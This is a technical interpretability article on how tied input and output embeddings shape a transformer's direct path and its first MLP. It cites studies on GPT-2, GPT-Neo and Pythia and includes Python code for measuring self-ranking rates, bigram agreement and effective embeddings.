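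At the bad minimum, the difference between the two token embeddings is zero. The repetition limit suggests why training gets stuck there. If the MLP is weak, any small difference between the embeddings, in any direction, makes the model predict more repeats. When p + q > 1, the data contain fewer repeats than the model predicts at the bad minimum, so every such change raises the loss. In an untied model, the embedding and unembedding differences can point in opposite directions, which makes the model predict fewer repeats and lowers the loss. Makkuva and colleagues proved that untying the matrices turns the bad minimum into a saddle point, where moving in some directions lowers the loss.

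Their experiments matched the theory. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the tied model learned the correct probabilities. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, it got stuck and gave a 1 a probability of about 38 per cent regardless of the current token. The output weights had shrunk to a length of about 0.01, so nearly all of the prediction came from the bias. On the same chain, the untied model learned that a 1 follows a 0 half the time. The difference in loss is small for this chain, at about 0.67 nats for the unigram prediction and 0.62 for the correct one.

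The paper proved that a bad minimum exists when p + q > 1, but not that there is none when p + q < 1. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, later settled this for a simplified tied model. They had noticed that the trained weight matrices were close to rank one, so they reduced the model to two numbers, the size e of the embedding difference and the strength w of the MLP, leaving out attention at first and setting the output bias to its best value. For p + q ≠ 1, the best solutions satisfy

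e² (1 + 2w|w|) = log[(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq)]

With no MLP, w is zero and the equation becomes e² = log R, the same formula as the repetition limit. If p + q > 1, the right-hand side is negative, so w must be below −1/√2, or about −0.71. In that case, the MLP writes a reversed copy of the embedding difference strong enough to change the difference's sign.

This analysis also found bad minima when p + q < 1. In both cases, the bad minima have e = 0. When p + q > 1, they occupy the region where w is above −1/√2, which includes the usual starting point near zero. When p + q < 1, they occupy the region where w is below −1/√2, far from that starting point. In the simplified model, p + q therefore determines whether training from small random weights is likely to end in a bad minimum, not whether bad minima exist.

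Makkuva and colleagues then tested a different starting point in the full one-layer model, again with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Small random weights led to the unigram loss. When they instead set every coordinate of the embedding difference to 0.5 and gave the two MLP matrices constant values of 1 and −1, training reached the correct bigram loss. The model was still tied, so a tied model can represent the bigram solution even though training from the usual start did not reach it.

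In the 2024 experiments, models with two or more layers also reached the lowest loss, whether or not they were tied, after their loss had stayed at the unigram level for a while. One reason may be that they used the earlier tokens. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports that such models develop induction heads, attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and use what followed them. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers can count pairs in this way efficiently, while a single layer would have to be exponentially large. A deeper tied model could therefore predict these sequences well without correcting its direct path.

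It is uncertain how far the training result carries over to language models, because they have many layers, large vocabularies and a final normalisation. But the condition behind the result is common in language. Most words seldom follow themselves, and any two words that follow each other more often than they repeat have an R below 1, like a two-token chain with p + q > 1.

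## Measuring the direct path in a trained model

Tying limits what a direct path can represent, but it doesn't determine what the direct path contains in a trained model. To find that out, you can compute D = W_E W_U from the weights and compare it with how often tokens follow each other in text.

### The procedure

Measuring the direct path starts from the raw weights, excluding any rows that match no token. Pythia-1B's embedding and unembedding matrices each have 50,304 rows, some of which are padding. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that the full model gives padding rows a mean probability below 0.0000003, but the direct path alone might rank them higher.

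The next choice is how to treat the final normalisation. Plain dot products are simplest, but they leave out the learned gain. The code below subtracts each embedding's mean and applies the gain. It omits the divisor, which doesn't affect the order of the tokens in a row, and the bias, which doesn't depend on the current token. Turning a row into probabilities requires the full normalisation, including the divisor and bias.

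```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "EleutherAI/pythia-160m"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).float().requires_grad_(False)
n = len(tok)                                  # leaves out padding rows
E = model.get_input_embeddings().weight[:n]
U = model.get_output_embeddings().weight[:n]  # one row per token
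g = model.gpt_neox.final_layer_norm.weight    # GPT-2: model.transformer.ln_f.weight
X = (E - E.mean(1, keepdim=True)) * g

# Ten highest entries in one row of D
a = tok.encode(" Barack")[0]
print(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens((X[a] @ U.T).topk(10).indices.tolist()))

# Self-ranking rate
top = torch.cat([(x @ U.T).argmax(1) for x in X.split(1024)])
print((top == torch.arange(n)).float().mean())

# Antisymmetric share, after centring over tokens
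Xc, Uc = X - X.mean(0), U - U.mean(0)
M = Uc.T @ Xc
size = ((Xc.T @ Xc) * (Uc.T @ Uc)).sum()
print((0.5 * (1 - (M * M.T).sum() / size)).clamp(min=0).sqrt())
```

The bigram counts should come from the model's training text, split with the model's tokenizer. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes counting single tokens and bigrams across it. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so researchers usually substitute OpenWebText, an open imitation of it.

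Three numbers summarise the comparison. One is the self-ranking rate, the share of tokens a for which D_aa is the highest entry in row a. Elhage and colleagues use a similar statistic to judge whether an attention head copies tokens.

The antisymmetric share measures how much of D depends on word order:

antisymmetric share = ‖(D − D^T) / 2‖ / ‖D‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The share is 0 for a symmetric table, 1 for a purely antisymmetric one and about 0.71 for a large table of independent random numbers with mean zero. The code first centres the table by subtracting its row and column means, as in the exact condition for a tied direct path. It computes both norms from d by d matrices, so it never builds the V by V table. With plain dot products, a tied model always has a share of 0 because its D is symmetric.

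Top-1 agreement is the share of tokens whose highest entry in D is also their most common successor in the text. It can be computed by comparing `top` with a list of those successors. Rare tokens have unreliable counts, so it helps to set a minimum count. Many tokens also share the same most common successor, such as a comma, so it helps to report how often guessing one successor for every token would be right.

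The first and third numbers constrain each other. If 95 per cent of tokens rank themselves first, top-1 agreement can't exceed 5 per cent plus the share of tokens that are most often followed by themselves.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a bigram score that allows a finer comparison, between whole distributions. The score is the average cross-entropy between the counted successors of a token and the model's predictions, and its minimum is the entropy of the counts. You could apply it to D, but D wasn't trained to predict alone. Its logits may be far too large or too small, which would worsen the score even if D ranked the successors perfectly.

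### GPT-2 returns the current token

In 2021, a researcher removed every layer from the smallest GPT-2, left out the position vectors, and ranked tokens by the dot products of their embeddings. Almost every token's top match was itself. The informal write-up gives no exact rate, but a commenter on a later forum thread described the same pattern and called the result a near-perfect autoencoder.

The reason is that the entry for tokens a and b is |e_a| |e_b| cos θ_ab. If all embeddings had the same length, every token would rank itself first, because only a vector's angle with itself is sure to have a cosine of 1. Another token b can win only if it is long enough and close enough in direction:

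|e_b| cos θ_ab > |e_a|

For example, suppose e_a has length 3, e_b has length 3.5, and their cosine is 0.9. When the input is token a, a scores 9 and b scores 9.45, so the direct path returns b. When the input is token b, b scores 12.25 and a scores 9.45, so the direct path again returns b.

GPT-2 often has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. Their embeddings point in similar directions, presumably because their meanings are close, and the version with the space tends to have a shorter embedding. So some tokens with a space return the same word without it. Other exceptions involve unprintable bytes and fragments of web code. Several of these return `BuyableInstoreAndOnline`, which has one of the twenty longest embeddings in the vocabulary. This may be because such strings were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the training text, so training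 left their embeddings crowded together.

None of these exceptions looks like a bigram. More common tokens also have shorter embeddings on average, so when a token doesn't return itself, it will tend to return a rarer one. Few tokens are followed most often by themselves, so GPT-2's top-1 agreement must be very low. But the test used plain dot products, and the final gain could change some of the rankings.

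### GPT-Neo returns the longest vector

GPT-Neo 125M also ties its input and output embeddings, but according to comments in a forum exchange, its direct path returns the token with the longest embedding whatever the input. The figures below come from that exchange, not from a paper.

The commenters first noticed that GPT-Neo's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. One measured an average cosine of 0.96 between pairs of embeddings, compared with 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2. Another found the cause, a large constant offset that all the embeddings share:

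| Quantity | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|
| Average length of an embedding | 11.4 |
| Length of the average embedding | 11 |
| Average cosine before centring | 0.93 |
| Average cosine after centring | 0.0024 |

If the embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel in the average, leaving a vector much shorter than 11. No one in the exchange explains why the two commenters' cosines, 0.96 and 0.93, differ.

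To see what the offset does to D, write each embedding as e_a = m + r_a, where m is the average embedding and r_a is what distinguishes token a. Then

e_a · e_b = |m|² + m · r_a + m · r_b + r_a · r_b

The first two terms are the same across row a, so they don't affect the ranking. The third depends only on b, so it changes each token's score by the same amount in every row. Only the last term depends on both tokens.

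The lengths in the table imply that the third term can easily outweigh a token's match with itself. The part r_a has a squared length of about 11.4² − 11², or 9, so a typical token gains 9 from matching itself. A token whose embedding extends only 0.8 further than the input's along the shared direction gains 11 × 0.8, or about 9, from the third term. A few tokens with unusually long embeddings can therefore outrank every other token in every row.

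Centring the input embeddings, by subtracting m from each one before recomputing D, separates the two effects. The term m · r_b disappears, so the ranking in each row depends only on r_a · r_b. If each token's highest score is then for itself, the offset was obscuring an ordinary tied direct path. GPT-Neo should show this result, since the commenter reported that its centred embeddings look normal, but the exchange doesn't include a self-ranking rate after centring.

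Centring only the output side wouldn't help, because that subtracts the same number from every entry in a row. TransformerLens's centring of W_E doesn't help either, because it centres each token's embedding separately, and the diagnosis needs the mean over all tokens.

The centred table helps with diagnosis, but the offset is still part of the model's direct path. The offset adds the same scores at every position, so later layers can use it as a per-token bias or cancel it. The final gain could also suppress it by being small in the coordinates where the offset is large. It is best to report the self-ranking rate before and after centring.

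### Untied models

For untied models, Elhage and colleagues got the "Barack" and "Obama" finding by reading individual entries of D, and they gave no overall measure of how well D agrees with bigram counts.

No one seems to have published the self-ranking rate, antisymmetric share or top-1 agreement for Pythia. *Representational Capacity* (2026) provides indirect evidence about self-ranking. It compares each token's embedding with the same token's unembedding in several untied models and finds them largely orthogonal. D_aa would then be close to zero for most tokens, and at least one of the tens of thousands of other entries in the row would almost always be higher.

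In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) made the closest measurement of how well D matches bigrams. They set every parameter to zero except the embeddings, the unembeddings and the normalisation, which leaves only the direct path. They then computed the surprisal (the negative log of the predicted probability) of each next token in a sample of web text, and correlated it with the surprisal from bigram counts. They also tried fitting a d by d matrix L between the embeddings and unembeddings, which replaces D with W_E L W_U.

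| Model | Direct path only | With linear map | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.680 |

By comparison, Chang and Bergen's best subnetworks, which kept some of the layers' parameters, reached at least 0.96 in all three models. Chang and Bergen conclude that the embeddings alone do not reproduce the bigram table of a zero-layer transformer.

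Even the moderate correlations may overstate how much bigram information D captures. Common tokens have low surprisal under almost any reasonable prediction, so a model that predicted from token frequencies alone would also correlate with the bigram counts. Chang and Bergen don't report this baseline, but the GPT-2 result suggests that it matters. If the retrained model is tied like the original, its direct path should mostly favour the current token, yet it has the highest correlation of the three.

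In Pythia 1B, the linear map raises the correlation from 0.628 to 0.936, so the two matrices hold most of the information needed for bigram prediction, but in directions that aren't aligned. The map also removes the limits of tying, because W_E L W_E^T doesn't have to be symmetric or give repeated tokens higher scores. Chang and Bergen warn that the tuned lens is hard to interpret in early layers, because a fitted map can produce bigram predictions from an embedding that no layer has processed.

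Individual entries of D can be misleading too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. Its parameter counts imply that it is untied. It has no normalisation, so D gives the direct path's exact contribution. The largest entry in the row for "IN" is for "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

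Turner and colleagues call such entries interference. Because the rank of D is limited, the model can't set every entry independently, but it can tolerate a large wrong entry if other paths push the same token down. To filter these out, they estimated how much removing an entry would change the model's predictions:

effectiveness of D_ab = ½ D_ab² × average of s_a p_b (1 − p_b)

Here s_a is 1 where the current token is a and 0 elsewhere, p_b is the full model's probability for b, and the average runs over all positions in a large text sample. An entry scores low if the full model never assigns b much probability after a. For "IN", the entry for "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective entries. "T" ranked first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations, which is consistent with "IN" tending to occur in capitalised text.

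The same sort would work on Pythia after dividing each entry by the final normalisation's divisor at that position. Finding the divisor requires running the model on text, so the result no longer describes the weights alone. The remaining entries may still be incorrect, because Turner and colleagues found some harmful weights among the effective ones.

### Bigram statistics early in training

D may resemble a bigram table much more closely at the start of training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived the weights of an attention-only transformer after a small number of training steps. Their model represents each token by its own coordinate instead of a learned embedding, so its V by V output matrix is the direct path. After s steps with learning rate η from small random weights, that matrix is approximately sηB, where

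B_ab = P(a) [P(b | a) − 1/V]

The formula follows from the first gradient step. An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/V, so the gradient raises the score of b after a in proportion to how far P(b | a) exceeds 1/V. The change is also proportional to P(a), the share of positions where a appears. D therefore starts as a table of centred probabilities weighted by frequency, before it could approach the log probabilities that a zero-layer model needs.

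Im and colleagues tested this on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the learned output matrix and the formula never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times larger, it stayed above 0.9 for 30 epochs and above 0.7 for all 100, while the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35.

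In Pythia-1.4B, they compared correlations between tokens in each layer's outputs rather than W_E W_U. The match was strong at first and weakened within the first 512 training steps, starting in the earlier layers. The result therefore doesn't show how well D matches bigrams in a fully trained Pythia.

The paper doesn't cover tied models. If we repeat the first-step calculation for a tied model with no layers or normalisation, the change in D is roughly proportional to B + B^T, so from the start D reflects how often two tokens are adjacent but not which comes first.

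Embeddings can also reflect bigram statistics without D becoming a bigram table. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, similarities between embeddings at first mostly followed similarities between the tokens' next-token distributions. Two weekdays, for example, would have similar embeddings because similar words follow them. In a tied model, this would give a pair of interchangeable tokens a high entry in D, even if neither ever follows the other.

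### What the layers leave to the direct path

In a deep model, training adjusts all paths together and the loss depends on their total, so D only supplies what the other paths do not. If D could take any value, the loss would be lowest with respect to D_ab when the full model's average probability for b after a equalled the observed frequency. This condition constrains the total prediction but does not determine D. If an MLP already raises the probability of "Obama" enough after "Barack", the best value for the corresponding entry of D may be zero.

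Attention can also predict bigrams. Ignoring normalisation, a head that attends only to the current token adds e_a W_V W_O W_U to the logits. This is a bigram table with a linear map between the embedding and unembedding, like the one Chang and Bergen fitted. Elhage and colleagues found a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current or the previous token.

The final normalisation reduces the direct path's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding has length 3 and the final residual stream has length 150. The divisor is about 50 times larger than for the embedding alone, so if the direct path produces a difference of 10 between two logits in the zero-layer calculation, it contributes only 0.2 to that difference in the full model. Layers may also erase part of the embedding. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons that write almost the opposite of the direction they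 read, and heads that seem to do the same for the current token.

You can measure the direct path's actual share of the logits by running the model on text, recording the divisor at each position, and comparing the scaled row of D with the full logits. You can also subtract the embedding from the final residual stream, keep the recorded divisor, and see how much the loss rises. But in a tied model, later layers may have learned to cancel the direct path's preference for the current token. Removing the embedding would leave that correction with nothing to cancel, so the loss could rise a lot even if D contains no useful bigrams.

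## Finding where the early layers predict the next token

GPT-2's direct path mostly returns the current token, but the full model seldom predicts a repeat. Some layer must therefore lower the current token's score and raise the scores of its likely successors. The first MLP is the obvious candidate because it changes each token's vector before any later layer uses it. The first layer of untied models makes a similar change, so tying can explain only part of the change in GPT-2.

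### How one layer can lift the limits

Leave out attention and normalisation, and write MLP(W_E) for the result of applying the first MLP to every row of W_E. In a tied model, the scores after the first MLP are

T = (W_E + MLP(W_E)) W_E^T

Swapping tokens a and b changes an entry by

T_ab − T_ba = MLP(e_a) · e_b − MLP(e_b) · e_a

The embeddings' own dot products cancel, and the two remaining terms need not be equal, so T can depend on word order. Its diagonal entries can also be negative, so a token no longer has to count as evidence for its own repetition.

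Suppose, for example, that "Barack" has the embedding (1, 0) and "Obama" has (0, 1). One neuron reads the first coordinate and writes (−1, 3), and another reads the second coordinate and writes (0, −1). "Barack" then becomes (0, 3) and "Obama" becomes (0, 0):

| Current token | Score for "Barack", before and after | Score for "Obama", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1, then 0 | 0, then 3 |
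| Obama | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 |

The first neuron removes "Barack" and writes "Obama", while the second only removes "Obama". Neither the symmetry limit nor the repetition limit applies to the new table.

On these two tokens the MLP acts as a linear map L, so this example doesn't need a non-linear function. A single linear map between the two uses of W_E is enough to remove both limits, and an attention head that attends to the current token could provide such a map.

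The map has to act on one side only. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) proposes deriving both matrices from a shared table Z, with W_E = Z T⁻¹ and W_U = T Z^T, where T is now an invertible d by d matrix. The two transforms cancel in the direct path, leaving the symmetric matrix Z Z^T.

Even with a linear map L, a tied model has less freedom than an untied one, because each token has only d numbers to describe both what follows it and what it follows. The model can use half of the embedding for each job and have L move the first half into the place of the second. This can produce any table of rank up to d/2, compared with d for an untied direct path. A non-linear MLP with enough neurons could remove this limit by writing a separate vector for each token, but the first MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has only 3,072 neurons for 50,257 tokens.

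### The effective embedding

If the first MLP rewrites every token's vector, a row of W_E may poorly describe what later layers receive. In *Copy Suppression*, a study of GPT-2 small, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) replaced W_E with an effective embedding. They switched off the first attention block so that no other token could affect the result, then used the first MLP's output for each token, without adding the original row of W_E.

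This code computes it for GPT-2, with the main choices as options:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()
tr = model.transformer
block = tr.h[0]

@torch.no_grad()
def effective_embedding(ids, position=None, self_attention=False, keep_stream=False):
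    x = tr.wte.weight[ids]
    if position is not None:
        x = x + tr.wpe.weight[position]
    if self_attention:      # every head attends only to the token itself
        v = block.attn.c_attn(block.ln_1(x)).chunk(3, dim=-1)[2]
        x = x + block.attn.c_proj(v)
    out = block.mlp(block.ln_2(x))
    return x + out if keep_stream else out

# Next tokens that the effective embedding of " Barack" promotes
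F = effective_embedding([tok.encode(" Barack")[0]])
scores = tr.ln_f(F) @ tr.wte.weight.T
print(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(scores[0].topk(10).indices.tolist()))
```

Switching attention off gives the MLP an input it never receives in normal use. Letting each head attend only to the current token is closer to a real run, because the MLP's input then includes the heads' output for that token. Both settings are approximations, since in real text the heads divide their attention among several tokens.

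Position matters less in GPT-2 small, where the token and position vectors lie mostly along different directions. The first position is an exception because its vector is much longer than the others, so a later position, or an average over several, is a better choice. Normalisation is necessary because the MLP was trained on normalised vectors. The MLP is non-linear, so an input of the wrong length changes the direction of its output as well as the size.

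Adding the residual stream to the MLP's output gives the vector that the next layer would receive, while the output alone shows only what the MLP added. Including the stream is the right choice for testing whether the current token no longer has the highest logit, because the MLP may be cancelling that token's embedding, which is in the stream but not in the MLP's output.

Pythia requires fewer choices, because its first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. The MLP's output is therefore an exact function of that token:

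```python
# Here model is a Pythia model and ids is a list of its token numbers
layer = model.gpt_neox.layers[0]
E = model.get_input_embeddings().weight
out = layer.mlp(layer.post_attention_layernorm(E[ids]))
```

McDougall and colleagues justify leaving out W_E with an experiment on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText. They gave the first MLP the embedding as usual, then subtracted the embedding from the residual stream before the second layer. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. GPT-2 small therefore does not measurably depend on the original embedding after the first MLP, or on the direct path that uses it.

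The result doesn't show that the MLP cancels the current token, because the embedding may be short compared with the MLP's output. In that case, removing the embedding would make little difference whatever the MLP wrote. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors and taking their dot product would help distinguish the two explanations.

The effective embedding is also only an approximation of what much later layers read. McDougall and colleagues tested this on an attention head in the eleventh layer. They took the vector the head received from each important earlier token and kept only its component along that token's effective embedding. The head's attention to those tokens averaged 0.21 before this change and fell by a median of 0.09.

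They then tried a different vector, which they call the context-free residual state. To compute it, they ran the model up to that head, letting each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker. With this vector, the median drop was 0.06. The vector includes what ten layers have added about the token, so it suits a late head better, but it no longer describes the first MLP.

### What happens without the first MLP

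Removing the first MLP harms GPT-2 small far more than removing most other MLPs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measures this on sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The score is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name. Removing the first MLP made the score negative, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit, while removing any other single MLP had little effect.

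Removing one MLP at a time can understate the importance of the later ones, though. When the researchers removed every MLP except the first, the score fell to −1.1, about as bad as removing the first alone. The later MLPs may be able to replace one another but not the first.

The same pattern appears on other tasks. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the first MLP was still the only one with a major effect on the name task after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on corrupted examples. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) studies sequences such as numbers and months, and found that the first and tenth MLPs mattered most.

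*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) isolates the weights that detect whether a noun is singular or plural. In GPT-2 small, removing these weights hurt verb agreement most in the first MLP, while removing an equal number of random weights as a control did little harm. In GPT-2 medium, removing the isolated weights hurt agreement most in the first two MLPs, but removing random weights did more harm in the first than in the second, so some of the damage in the first may be general disruption.

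These experiments show that later layers depend on the first MLP, but they don't show that it predicts the next token. Choosing between two names or making a verb agree with its subject requires information about earlier tokens, which attention heads must retrieve. The first MLP may matter because it writes a fuller description of each token for those heads to use. Several of these papers call the first MLP an extended or further embedding, and that description fits this explanation at least as well as it fits early prediction.

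For the sequence task, the researchers read the intermediate states of GPT-2 small as tokens. After "1 2 3", the leading token was "3" at some point between the seventh and ninth MLPs, and it changed to the next number only after the tenth. The switch from the current token to its successor can therefore come in late layers, at least when the successor depends on a pattern.

Untied models also fail without their first layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and tested them on a million tokens from the Pile. In both families, deleting a middle layer changed relatively few predictions, but deleting the first spread probability over many tokens and made the output nearly useless. They infer that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, especially in Pythia.

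### Bigram subnetworks in GPT-2 and Pythia

Chang and Bergen searched each trained model directly for a small set of parameters that would still predict bigrams when all the others were set to zero. They call this set a bigram subnetwork.

The search leaves the values of the parameters unchanged and trains a mask that decides which to keep. Each parameter has a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and training gradually pushes these values towards one end or the other. With M for the mask, |M| for its number of entries and ‖M‖₁ for their sum, the loss is

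loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model) + λ ‖M‖₁ / |M|

The first term rewards good bigram predictions and the second penalises keeping parameters, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. Chang and Bergen always kept the embeddings, the unembeddings and the normalisation, so the mask covered only the attention and MLP weights. They trained on web text and scored each subnetwork by correlating its surprisals with surprisals computed from bigram counts.

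With enough parameters, every model reached a correlation above 0.95. The improvement levelled off at about 10 million parameters regardless of model size. For closer study, Chang and Bergen chose the smallest subnetwork that stayed within 0.04 of the correlation they got without a size penalty:

| Model | Embeddings | Parameters kept | Share of non-embedding parameters | Correlation | Full model's correlation |
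|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 0.90 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | Tied | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Pythia 160M | Untied | 7.24 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | Untied | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |

GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M have the same number of non-embedding parameters, but GPT-2 small's subnetwork needed only an eighth as many parameters as Pythia's to reach nearly the same correlation. GPT-2 small ties its embeddings, so it should have needed the larger subnetwork if tying were the reason for most of the subnetwork's computation. This doesn't show that tying makes bigram prediction easier, because the two models also differ in training data and layer design.

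In both families, the first MLP held more of the subnetwork than any other block. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, MLPs held 82.1 per cent of it and attention held 17.9 per cent. Most of the attention parameters were in the value and output matrices, which transform a token's vector, rather than in the query and key matrices, which determine where to attend. Other layers also contribute. The subnetwork spread to more layers during training, and Chang and Bergen note that other researchers have found neurons throughout a model that respond to one token and promote the tokens that tend to follow it.

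The subnetwork's location is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mask also favoured the first MLP in models with random weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in early layers may be the cause. The search can also find a good bigram predictor in untrained layers. When they gave a randomly initialised Pythia 1B its trained embeddings and unembeddings, they found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the fully trained model.

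A second set of tests supports the claim that trained models use these parameters. Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model raised the loss sharply, and the model then repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of parameters of the same size, spread over the same blocks, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to imitate each full model instead of bigram counts. In Pythia 1B, the resulting set contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

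Their last measurement tracks the change from current token to next token. Using about 128,000 tokens in context, they fitted two linear maps for each layer, one from that layer's vectors back to the input embeddings and one forward to the final vectors. Each map has d eigenvalues, which can be complex numbers. The angle of an eigenvalue measures how far the map rotates vectors in the corresponding directions, and they used the median angle as the distance between the two sets of vectors.

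| Model measured | Angle to input, before and after first layer | Angle to output, before and after first layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, full model | 0° to 56.2° | 70.5° to 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | 0° to 47.0° | 68.5° to 34.5° |

In both cases, the first layer moves the vectors away from the embeddings and towards the final predictions. The two rows aren't directly comparable, since one describes a full model and the other a subnetwork. But Chang and Bergen found the same sharp change in the full Pythia models, and random subnetworks showed much less of it.

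Untied Pythia thus makes the same kind of change in its first layer as tied GPT-2. This agrees with *Representational Capacity*, which found that a token's embedding and unembedding are nearly orthogonal in untied models, so the layers must move vectors from one space to the other. Tying may contribute to this change in GPT-2, but it can't be the whole cause. Chang and Bergen say their results are consistent with a hidden bigram prediction in the first layer, but they don't claim that the layer makes one.

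### Other explanations for the change

An untied model could in principle store bigrams in its direct path and leave the first MLP free for other computation. One reason not to is that attention heads also read the embeddings, and a vector that predicts the next token well may identify the current token poorly. The first MLP lets the model keep one vector for identifying the current token and compute another for predicting the next one.

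The MLP's non-linearity may also help, though its importance seems to vary. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps between the embeddings and unembeddings, and these accounted for most of the bigram prediction in the retrained GPT-2 small and in Pythia 1B, but much less in Pythia 160M. They fitted each map to match the subnetwork's final vectors rather than the bigram probabilities, so better linear maps may exist.

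The first layer may also combine the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, which Lad and colleagues call detokenization. They found that early attention heads attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do, and that in the first few layers attention writes more to the residual stream than the MLPs do. Detokenization could explain why deleting the whole first layer is so harmful and, in GPT-2, part of the first MLP's importance. It can't explain what the first MLP does in Pythia, because that MLP receives only the current token.

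A test on GPT-2 could measure how much the first MLP's output depends on other tokens by replacing it at each position with the effective embedding of the current token and measuring how much the loss rises. A small rise would mean the MLP depends almost entirely on the current token. A large rise confined to multi-token words would support detokenization.

Removing the current token is the only task that tying itself creates, but the first MLP need not perform it. McDougall and colleagues discuss whether late attention heads might do so. They study a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. For 84.7 per cent of the model's vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. One of their three theories for why such heads form is that they suppress the high score a tied direct path gives the current token.

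The evidence for this theory is mixed. The strongest such heads McDougall and colleagues found were in tied models, but weaker ones also occur in Pythia, where the direct path gives no such score. They suggest checking whether tokens attend to themselves in these heads early in training. If tokens don't, the heads could not have formed to remove the current token.

A more direct test of the first MLP is to compare the self-ranking rate, the share of tokens whose top-scoring prediction is the token itself, before and after that layer, keeping the embedding in the residual stream. If tying makes the first MLP remove the current token, the rate should fall steeply in GPT-2 but be low from the start in Pythia. Top-1 agreement with bigram counts would show whether likely next tokens rank first instead. Chang and Bergen's angles can't be used to test for either change, because a vector can rotate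 a long way and still match the current token.

### The tuned-lens comparison

Both kinds of model may make this change, but Lopardo and colleagues argue that tying makes it harder. They trained a tuned lens on every layer of three tied and three untied models, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between each lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The divergence is zero when the two predictions match.

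| Tied model | Divergence at the input | Untied model | Divergence at the input | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | about 17 | Pythia-2.8B | about 7 | about 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 25 | Qwen3-8B | about 12 | about 13 |

The tied model starts further from its final prediction in every pair. The gap between GPT-Neo and Pythia grows to about 15 bits before it narrows. Their curves start to converge at around layer 10, as do the Qwen3 curves, while the OLMo gap narrows gradually. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that tied embeddings suit the output better than the early layers, so that the first layer contributes less effectively and later layers must compensate.

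The symmetry limit can't explain the gap, because at the input the lens places a trained d by d matrix between the embeddings and the unembeddings, which can make the table asymmetric. The lens for a tied model still has the weaker limit described earlier, that each token's d numbers must serve as both input and output. This might account for some of the gap, but the sizes of the figures point to another cause.

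A lens that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most log₂ V. This is about 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3, whose vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens. The lens divergences for both tied models exceed these limits, so on average their trained lenses did worse than a uniform guess. This assumes that the divergence is taken from the final prediction to the lens's prediction, as in the original tuned lens. An affine map can do much better by ignoring its input and always giving roughly the same prediction, so the two lenses were probably far from the best that training could reach.

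The lens's starting point could explain why. The original tuned lens starts as the identity map, so at first it returns the direct path's prediction. In a tied model like GPT-2, that prediction is the current token with high confidence, which is almost always wrong. If the current token's logit is 20 above that of a likely successor, the successor starts with a surprisal of about 29 bits. An untied model's direct path doesn't favor the current token in this way, so training has less to correct. Lopardo and colleagues trained the lenses for the same number of steps, which would leave the tied lens with a higher divergence even if both could eventually reach the same value.

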